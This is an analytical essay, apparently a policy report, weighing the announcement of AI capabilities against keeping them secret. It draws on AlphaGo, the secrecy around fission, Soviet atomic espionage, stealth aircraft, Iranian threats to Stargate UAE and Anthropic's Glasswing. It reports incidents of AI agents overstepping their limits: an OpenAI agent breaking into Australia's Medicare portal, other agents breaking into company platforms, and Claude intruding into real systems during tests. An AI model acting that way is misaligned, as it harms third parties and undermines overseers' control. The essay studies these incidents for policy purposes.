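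Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born investor who had run Google's business in China, called the match China's "Sputnik moment" in *AI Superpowers* (2018), after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told *The New York Times* in 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on politicians. Neither account comes from the officials who wrote the plan, but the professors' account is better evidence because they had been close to those officials.

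China had also begun promoting AI before AlphaGo's win. Internet Plus, a government programme of July 2015, listed AI among its priorities. Officials issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, two months after the win, so they had presumably started drafting it earlier. In October 2016 the Obama administration published an AI research strategy. China's 2017 plan cited the strategies of other developed countries as a reason for urgency, and the American strategy would have been more useful than a Go match to officials drafting a national plan.

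AlphaGo probably raised AI in China from one item on a list of technologies to a national goal with a target date, perhaps a year or so sooner than would otherwise have happened. Chinese companies were already hiring AI researchers and using AI in their products before 2016, so some national plan would have come anyway. The match was a good way to reach politicians because they could understand the result without knowing anything about neural networks.

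### The al-Qaeda memorandum

An al-Qaeda memorandum provides a clear example of an attention hazard. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, wrote to its military chief that despite the extreme danger of chemical and biological weapons, the group had noticed them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying in public about how easy they were to make. Alan Cullison, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*, found the memorandum on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled the city in 2001. He described the group's internal correspondence in *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004).

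Almost no AI case has a record like this. Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, with no reason to flatter or embarrass Western officials, and he said the idea came from their warnings, in particular their concern that biological weapons were easy to make. These weapons were well known in 1999, but a small group without a state's resources might have assumed it could not make them until it heard American experts worry that anyone could.

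Al-Qaeda's interest in mass killing probably had other sources besides the warnings. Members had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had shown what a private group could attempt when it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Zawahiri was also arguing for a new project, and pointing out that the enemy feared a weapon is a natural way to recommend it.

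Al-Qaeda's weapons project began with a budget of only a few thousand dollars. The group recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and later a Malaysian with a degree in biology, who spent months in 2001 trying to grow anthrax near Kandahar. No one has shown that they produced a usable weapon. The warnings seem to have changed the group's aims more than its abilities. American officials had an honest reason for the warnings, since they were trying to persuade hospitals and Congress to prepare.

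### Do timeline claims provoke racing or caution?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called in its first recommendation for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Five months earlier Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in the widely read essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that the American government would eventually run the effort to build it.

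The commission's proposal for a crash programme makes sense only if AGI is near. But critics pointed out that the commission offered little evidence that Beijing was running a crash programme of its own. If China was not already racing to build AGI, the recommendation gave officials in Beijing a new reason to start.

The commission can only advise. The closest official language to its proposal came a year later, when President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the mission's purpose was to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build AGI. The large AI laboratories were already spending so much on their own models that the government had less need to start from nothing than it did in 1942.

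Claims about AI timelines can frighten governments as well as tempt them. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay described leading models as already showing signs of escaping human control, and raised the possibility that rapidly self-improving AI could endanger humanity's survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment knew of no stronger language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

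Both the predictions of American laboratories and the behaviour of their systems may have contributed to that alarm. By November, Chinese readers had heard about OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's platform, which was better evidence of lost control than any forecast. An essay in a party journal can also serve several purposes, such as preparing officials for new rules and presenting China abroad as the responsible power.

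A government can race to develop AI and still be cautious about it. In March 2026 the White House wanted American companies to stay ahead of China, and by June it had also asked them to hand over powerful models for testing, without giving up the first aim. A government that expects very powerful AI within a few years has reason both to want it first and to fear it. Whether it puts speed or caution first may depend on what officials believe about their rivals. If they think the other side will press on regardless, they will see caution as a way of falling behind.

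### Two models of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled this reasoning mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

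A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. Losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster when e is 1, and the team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by an amount d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by dropping its own safety to just below s − d. That is worth doing if

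s − d > (1 − e) × s

which is the same as s > d ÷ e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of d ÷ e and no more. (If d is larger than e, it can afford full safety.) With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With a lead of 0.1 it is 90%. Close races between bitter enemies are the most dangerous.

The surprising result is about information. The table shows the average chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the model's equations with every skill level in the range equally likely.

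| What each team knows | Skill from 0 to 2, e = 1 | Skill from 0 to 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's skill | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' skill | 42% | 42% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams have no idea where they stand, because they then have less to gain by skipping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. But a laboratory already knows roughly how good its own system is, so a capability announcement mostly moves teams from the second row to the third. That step raises the risk in the first column and lowers it in the second, where more leading teams learn that they are far enough ahead to be careful.

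The model also leaves out much of what governments do. Its teams can't negotiate, inspect or steal, and their skill is fixed, so an announcement can't lead them to spend more. The number of teams is also fixed, but Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can add to the danger. This suggests that an announcement like Japan's in 1981 could also increase the danger if it draws new competitors into the race.

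*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, relaxes the earlier model's assumption that even a tiny lead guarantees victory. In their model, a lead only improves a team's chances of winning, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that learning a rival's strength can raise or lower the danger. Teams that learn they are evenly matched compete harder and neglect safety, but if they learn that one is far ahead, they have less reason to cut corners because doing so is unlikely to change who wins.

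By this logic, a test score that puts a Chinese model just behind an American one should worry people more than a score that shows a large gap. Moonshot reported a narrow gap when it announced that Kimi K3 nearly matched Fable 5. But in both theoretical models, a country that is far behind can only give up or take more risk, while a real government could also try to slow the leader down.

### The case for expecting sabotage

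In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that any great power would act to stop a rival from building an AI that could give the rival lasting dominance, or that might escape control and kill everyone. They expect a threatened state to spy on the project, then tamper with its training runs, and if necessary attack its power supply or data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

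This led them to oppose the commission's Manhattan Project. They argued that a vast secret-weapons programme would be impossible to hide, and that China would see it as a bid for supremacy and respond. In their view, a government that announces such a bid invites sabotage. They favour more transparency between rivals rather than concealment, because the stand-off they describe is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and knows what would provoke an attack. They also favour building data centres far from cities.

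Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the deterrence Hendrycks and colleagues describe is weak because states can't easily observe each other's AI progress. Unlike a missile silo, a better training method doesn't show up in satellite photographs, and a laboratory could spread its work over many sites. States might miss a real breakthrough, or attack a rival because of an imaginary one. If that is right, announcements matter more than Hendrycks and colleagues allow, because rivals with poor information would rely on whatever the laboratories say, including the hype.

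Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND were sceptical for other reasons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Each side in the Cold War knew that a nuclear attack would bring ruin in return, but a state that sabotages a data centre can't be sure that it will delay its rival for long or that the rival won't respond with something worse. That uncertainty could deter the saboteur rather than its rival.

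### Iran and the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi

In 2026, a state threatened the famous AI project Stargate UAE during the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran in February. Stargate UAE is a $30 billion computing cluster planned by OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and several American partners. It is the first part of a five-gigawatt campus that the US and Emirati governments announced during President Trump's visit in May 2025.

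In early April 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video promising the "complete and utter annihilation" of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Iran threatened to strike if the United States attacked its power plants. The Guards had already named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets", among them Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and G42 (w.media, *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*, 2026).

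Reuters confirmed the video in September, in a report The Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The video included a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the location, near an air base that hosts American troops, was correct. The partners had publicised the project but kept its exact location private. Iran apparently found it anyway, which isn't surprising for a site meant to cover ten square miles.

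Iran's threat doesn't fit the argument of Hendrycks and colleagues very well. Its leaders gave no sign of wanting to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence. They wanted a valuable target within range of their missiles. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* interprets the attacks on Gulf states as pressure on Washington to accept a ceasefire, while the Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues that Iran wanted to frighten investors and failed. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, gave an economic reason in November, when he told CNN that attacks on American-linked data centres could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*).

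Iran's earlier attacks are also evidence that fame was not the main cause. In March its strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, all ordinary cloud facilities little known outside the industry. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) cites earlier strikes of this kind as a reason to take the April video seriously. It adds that AI increasingly supports American military decisions, which gives an enemy a military reason to attack the computers.

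Publicity probably affected which project Iran chose to name. Stargate UAE wasn't yet running in April, so destroying it would have interrupted no service. But Trump's visit and OpenAI's name had made it a symbol of American AI abroad, so a threat against it was sure to make headlines, unlike a threat against an unnamed Amazon data centre. If the partners had built the campus without ceremony, Iran would still have had a reason to attack data centres in the Gulf, but it would have had one fewer famous project to name in a video.

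By October, Rezaei was no longer singling out one project. He threatened "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" if heavy fighting resumed, the Associated Press reported in *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (Fortune, 2026).

The Emirates began to rethink the campus soon after the first missiles fell, before the video appeared or at about the same time. Four of Reuters' sources said it would probably become a network of smaller sites around the country. Officials were considering putting some of them underground or inside mountains, with interceptors to stop drones and missiles. G42 said work was progressing as planned. According to The Nightly's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, the first phase has stopped using the Stargate name. OpenAI has also dropped the brand from newer projects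 elsewhere, so the change may have nothing to do with Iran.

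## Whether keeping quiet protects a technology

The partners in Stargate UAE publicized the project and kept only its address secret. A company or government that announces nothing is a better test of whether silence protects a technology. If thieves and foreign states still find out about the work, announcements can't be the only source of risk. The atomic bomb is the best-documented case, because physicists first published freely and then stopped, and a rival government left records of how it learned about the work.

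### How physicists stopped publishing on fission

The physicist Leo Szilard heard in January 1939 that scientists had split uranium atoms, and discussed his concern with colleagues at Columbia University, according to Physics Today (1976). If each split atom released enough neutrons to split more than one other, the reaction would grow and a bomb might be possible. Szilard didn't want German scientists to read how many neutrons each split atom released.

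That spring, Szilard's group enlisted the Danish physicist Niels Bohr to help persuade others to withhold their results. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account known as the Smyth Report, describes how the plan failed. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused, apparently because an American had sent a letter on the subject to a journal before everyone had joined. Publication continued for about another year, though a few authors held papers back.

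Joliot's team published its neutron count in *Nature* on 22 April 1939. Two days later, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to German military officials that the latest nuclear physics might lead to an explosive far more powerful than any existing one. The German army began funding uranium research that autumn. Open publication therefore probably helped draw a hostile state into the field, as Szilard had feared.

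Newspapers also covered the subject. On 30 April 1939 *The New York Times* reported that a small amount of uranium could wreck New York, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of the public reaction, says it was common knowledge that year that a hugely destructive bomb had come closer.

In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals published, mainly to stop papers on uranium. Most American work on fission soon went unpublished, though no law required this.

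This silence may have misled the Germans about graphite. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found that very pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them, and Szilard insisted on keeping the result secret. In 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg tested less pure graphite and concluded that graphite wouldn't work. The Germans relied on heavy water instead, which was scarce and came mostly from one Norwegian plant. A published American measurement would have exposed Bothe's mistake, though historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered, because German officials also thought pure graphite would cost too much.

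### Flerov and the missing papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. They reported it in an American journal, and no American responded. According to JF Ptak Science Books, the physicist Herbert York later wrote that Igor Golovin, a Soviet colleague, believed this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb.

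In 1942 Flerov, then a lieutenant in the armed forces, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the work had become secret. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, as The New York Review of Books recounts from David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

Flerov could draw this conclusion only because American physicists had published so much before. A sudden gap in a busy field is suspicious, especially to an expert who knows whose papers to expect. Flerov would not have noticed silence from a laboratory that had never published anything.

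Flerov's letter probably made less difference than its fame suggests. According to *Bomb Geographies* (Högselius and Klüppelberg), Soviet spies had reported a large British and American effort soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. So several months before Flerov wrote, Moscow already had better information than his inference.

Published papers hadn't persuaded Soviet officials either. In February 1941 Viktor Maslov, a physicist in Kharkiv, wrote to the defence commissar to propose military work on atomic energy. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) drew on recent research papers, "most of them published abroad", but no bomb programme followed that year. Another scientist's letter, which used foreign silence as an argument, also wasn't enough.

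Stalin started a small atomic bomb programme in late 1942 and early 1943, after prodding from scientists and reports from spies, according to an archive's summary of a letter by Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head. He greatly expanded it in August 1945, two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, when he set up a powerful committee under Lavrenty Beria to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. Stalin already knew about the American project, so Hiroshima changed his priorities much more than his knowledge. A state that has known about a technology for years may still react strongly when a rival shows that it works.

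### Spies inside a silent project

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, joined British research on the atomic bomb in 1941. Later that year he offered information to Soviet intelligence, so the Soviets did not need a public statement to lead them to him. He then moved with the British team to the United States and, in 1944, to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

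The Manhattan Project had guards, censored mail and rules that kept scientists from learning about one another's work. Fuchs still gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, separately gave them information about the same design. Having two sources mattered because Soviet officials worried that the Americans were feeding them false plans.

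In October 1944 Merkulov, the Soviet commissar of state security, wrote to Beria about his service's efforts to obtain information on the atomic bomb (Merkulov 1944). John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev estimate in *Spies* (2009) that Soviet intelligence obtained about 10,000 pages in total. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium design.

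Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two in building an atomic bomb. The Soviets had capable physicists and would have built one eventually without spying, so secrecy could only have delayed them.

The same secrecy worked much better against Germany. In August 1945, British officers secretly recorded ten captured German scientists, who were astonished by the news of Hiroshima. Some at first refused to believe it. As far as anyone knows, the Germans had no spy like Fuchs in the project and had to rely on what they could read or work out themselves, whereas the Soviets had sympathisers who already worked there. Silence protects best against people who depend on public information and least against people with access, such as Ding, who used his to get Google's files.

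### What the Smyth Report added

The US government published the Smyth Report less than a week after Hiroshima. Officials thought voters should know about the bomb, and wanted to make clear what the project's thousands of former workers could discuss. They expected the Soviets to discover most of the report's contents soon anyway.

The report described the project's size and which methods of making bomb material had worked, but left out how the plutonium bomb was put together. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the historian Michael Gordin describes how Soviet engineers used the report as a general guide to separating uranium, a checklist of problems and a textbook for newcomers.

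Soviet spies had already collected much of this material, often in more detail. But their files went to only a handful of people, who had to conceal where the information came from, while a published book could go to thousands of engineers. The book also let Soviet scientists compare stolen documents with an official account. The report probably saved the Soviets some time, though nobody has shown how much. It can't have started their programme, which was already more than two years old.

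Physicists elsewhere also found the Smyth report useful. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, some who wrote a book on atomic energy in 1946 insisted that a foreign physicist could work out everything in it from the Smyth report and recent journals. Szilard had also changed position. CERN Courier recounts that he was among the Chicago scientists who warned during the war that the ideas behind the bomb couldn't stay secret, and who wanted international control instead.

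### Stealth aircraft, half revealed

Governments can also announce that a capability exists while hiding how it works. On 22 August 1980 the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that American engineers could build aircraft that existing air defences couldn't intercept. Lockheed had been flying a small secret test plane since 1977.

In August 1980, after reporters had published parts of the story, US Defense Secretary Harold Brown said that denying the stealth aircraft programme was no longer credible. The Pentagon would admit that stealth existed but keep the details secret. Republicans suspected a political motive, because President Carter was running for re-election and had cancelled a new bomber in 1977. The US Air Force had its first operational stealth aircraft, the F-117, by 1983 but didn't release a photograph of it until 1988.

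Soviet scientists helped make stealth possible. In 1962 Moscow let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish a theory of how radar waves scatter from edges. The US Air Force translated it, and Lockheed used it to calculate which shapes would be hard to detect. The Soviets therefore had part of the method without recognising its value. Brown's announcement drew their attention to it, but they couldn't catch up quickly without the shapes, materials and years of testing.

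Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* cites the F-117 and the B-2 stealth bomber as examples of weapons revealed for strategic effect. Concealment delays a rival's response, but Mahnken points out that disclosure may provoke it to spend money on defences against something it only partly understands. War on the Rocks counts both unveilings as successes against the Soviet Union. Their effect is hard to prove because the Soviets were spending heavily on air defence long before 1980.

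Keeping the details secret didn't remove the risk that an employee would sell them. In 1984 the FBI arrested Thomas Cavanagh, a Northrop stealth engineer who was in debt, for trying to sell documents to undercover agents he believed were Soviet spies. He knew about the work from his job, not from Brown's announcement.

### When revealing a secret pays

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, the political scientists Green and Long try to explain when a state will reveal its "clandestine capabilities" to a rival. These capabilities work only as long as the rival doesn't know about them. A state can't deter a rival with a capability it keeps hidden, but revealing it may allow the rival to find a defence.

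Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal such a capability when they could duplicate it, so that losing it would not be a disaster, and when it is doubtful that the rival could counter it.

Suppose a navy can track a rival's submarines by the noise of their pumps. Revealing this might persuade the rival that its submarines aren't safe and that it can't win a war. But if the rival can fit quieter pumps within a year, the navy would soon lose its advantage, so it should keep quiet. If replacing the pumps would take 15 years, or if the navy can also track the submarines in another way, it has much less to lose by revealing what it can do.

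Replying in *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) point to the risk that the technology will spread. This matters greatly in AI because a rival that can't defend itself against a better model may still be able to build one. Revealing a capability can therefore be damaging even when no countermeasure to it exists.

Green and Long's conditions imply different choices for an intelligence agency and for Anthropic. An agency that uses an AI model to find flaws for spying should keep them secret, since each flaw works only until somebody fixes it. Anthropic made its announcement so that software companies would fix the flaws Mythos had found. The theory also concerns states that want to deter one another. A company that publishes a test score to attract customers benefits in a different way, even if a foreign government sees the score as a threat.

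### Why AI companies find secrecy hard

The government funded the Manhattan Project and could restrict its workers' movements, and the project didn't have to sell anything. AI companies have customers, investors, contractors, employees who can resign, and buildings that anyone can photograph.

Employees who change jobs spread knowledge even when nobody steals a file. California, where many of the leading American AI laboratories are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million. Researchers who move can't lawfully take documents, but they remember which experiments failed, and that can save a new employer months of work.

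Contractors learn about products before the public does. In June 2025 *Business Insider* found that Scale AI, which prepared training data for several developers, had left confidential project files for Meta, Google and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. The group that got into Mythos also relied on a contractor's access. Developers make such mistakes too, as Anthropic did when it left its draft announcement of Mythos in a public database.

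Large computing projects are hard to hide. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published thermal images of xAI's data centre in Memphis that showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15. That November the research organisation Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the size and construction schedule of the largest AI data centres, based on satellite images, permits and other public documents. Outsiders can use such evidence to estimate how much computing power a company will have and when, but not to learn its training methods.

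Even if an AI company announces nothing, its large purchases can appear in its suppliers' disclosures, because the suppliers' investors also need information. In June 2025 Oracle disclosed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year without naming the customer, and within weeks journalists had identified the customer as OpenAI.

Selling a product reveals still more. When OpenAI launched its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from customers, partly to keep competitors from copying it. Within 130 days, DeepSeek had released its own reasoning model, R1. Hiding the reasoning gave OpenAI a lead of only a few months, whether DeepSeek worked out the method independently or with help from OpenAI's outputs.

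Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has come closer to silence. It planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and it published almost nothing about its research. Investors still valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, largely because of Sutskever's reputation. Although the company hid its methods and results, a spy could still learn from the business press that it might have something worth stealing.

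### OpenAI's delay over the Medicare breach

Keeping quiet can also prompt a government to get involved, as OpenAI found in Australia. That case concerns a security incident rather than a claim about what a model could do, so it is evidence about concealment and only indirectly about capability announcements.

An internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

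| Date in 2026 | Days since the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| About 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 28 September | 101 | OpenAI publishes an apology |
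| 10 November | 144 | The government announces plans for an AI safety regulator |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, so it may not have known for most of the first 54 days. It then waited at least 29 days before telling Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon accepted that it should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

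The government was slow as well. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox for tips from the public, and staff didn't notice it for almost 36 hours. More than a week then passed before the news reached the prime minister's office.

Officials were furious about the months of delay before OpenAI's disclosure, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time.

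In November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The planned regulator could penalise companies that don't report cyber incidents quickly, breach safety obligations or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal penalties, including a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

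The reporting duty is clearly a response to the delay. The proposals on safety checks and criminal law have more to do with the breach itself, and the government might have made them even if OpenAI had reported it immediately. The government was already working on AI policy, and experts were commenting on a new government Office of AI by 16 July (Scimex, 2026), almost two months before OpenAI's email. The delay probably made the response faster and harsher, and it gave ministers a simple argument for compulsory reporting.

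OpenAI might have avoided all this by telling no one. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. But OpenAI was investigating many similar incidents and had told more than 100 organisations around the world about them by early October, so it would have struggled to keep this one secret for long. If an employee or another victim had exposed it, ministers would have had a much better reason to accuse the company of a cover-up.

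### Secrets that stayed secret

People know about Fuchs, stealth and the Medicare breach because the secrets eventually came out. Secrets that were kept are missing from the record, which makes silence look less effective than it may be.

A few well-kept secrets become public decades later. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, before Diffie and Hellman published theirs in 1976. The agency didn't let them tell the public until 1997. A historian listing successful secrets in 1990 would probably have left out GCHQ's work. GCHQ protected that work for more than 20 years, but academics still discovered the same ideas.

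Even famous cases can take a long time to understand. Soviet records of the bomb project became widely available only after the Cold War, as Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. Until then, Western historians had little chance to compare Flerov's letter with what spies had already told Moscow. Intelligence agencies haven't opened their files on any of the AI cases from 2025 and 2026. A laboratory may also already have a valuable method that no rival has stolen or even suspected, and outsiders would have no way to count it among the cases where secrecy worked.

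## Weighing openness against security, item by item

Keeping a capability secret may prevent thieves from hearing of it, but announcing it gives defenders time to prepare, outside experts claims to check and lawmakers facts to work from. It also warns everyone else. A company could get some of these benefits by telling far fewer people, so it is often more useful to compare a public announcement with private disclosure than with silence.

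### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give the makers of important software a head start before abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview spread to people who might misuse them. Anthropic said that by 22 May 2026 it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In October Anthropic raised the total to at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

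Outsiders can't check most of this. The October total comes from a survey of only some of the partners, and companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products without saying which flaws Mythos found, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. The total also counts flaws that partners verified, without showing how many they fixed.

The record is better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scans this software with Mythos and other Claude models and publishes running totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

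| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports the maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws the maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some of those flaws may not be real. The pace of patching is limited by how much work people can do. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on sale to the public.

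Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck thinks the results fall well short of the publicity. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, in Anthropic's ledger, which has an entry for each finding. Anthropic's separate dashboard went from 421 patches to 629 over the same two months, so the ledger is probably incomplete or out of date. Garrity had noticed the mismatch in September and suspected poor record-keeping.

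Garrity's other criticisms are harder to answer. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

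VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. That may be right, but the number would be just as low if a programme got flaws fixed before attackers heard of them.

### Did Glasswing need an announcement?

Most of Glasswing's repair work didn't need a public announcement. Partners needed the model and a contact at Anthropic, and some had both weeks before the launch. Open-source maintainers received confidential reports. By long-standing convention, people who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out, so users have time to update. If Anthropic had launched Glasswing quietly, the partners would have found roughly the same flaws at roughly the same time.

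The announcement may have done more for organisations outside the programme. Anthropic says, without giving figures, that Glasswing spurred many of them to search their own code with models already on sale. This benefit depended on publicity, because a hospital or a small software company wouldn't have received a private briefing. Publicity also gives IT departments a reason to install patches sooner.

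Anthropic could have told everyone to patch faster without mentioning Mythos. That would have given attackers less information, but Anthropic itself says such advice isn't new, and a general warning would probably have had much less effect than disclosing a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

The announcement also let people test the company's claims. Garrity began counting within ten days of the launch, before Anthropic had published a ledger, because the company had publicly claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws. If it had made that claim only in a private briefing, officials would have had to take its word or run their own tests.

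### Outside checks, laws and public warnings

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company estimates how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research. After seeing unpublished material, METR concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim. At the time, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with METR's updated review.

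Even preparing for a check can reveal mistakes. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

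In these cases METR needed private access more than it needed a public announcement. But when a company publishes a claim, evaluators have something specific to dispute, and if their review is also published, the company will find it awkward to ignore their findings.

Lawmaking depends more on publicity. Officials can write an executive order after confidential briefings, and the White House had received several before it drafted the June order on AI and cybersecurity, but a legislature has to argue in public. Members who learn about a model in a classified session can't easily cite what they learned in debate, and neither voters nor the company's competitors can point out what the briefing omitted.

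A warning to the general public offers less protection, since most people can do little about an AI model that finds software flaws except install updates. It matters more for letting people object, because they can't ask who gave a company permission to build such a system if they don't know it exists.

### The case against secret development

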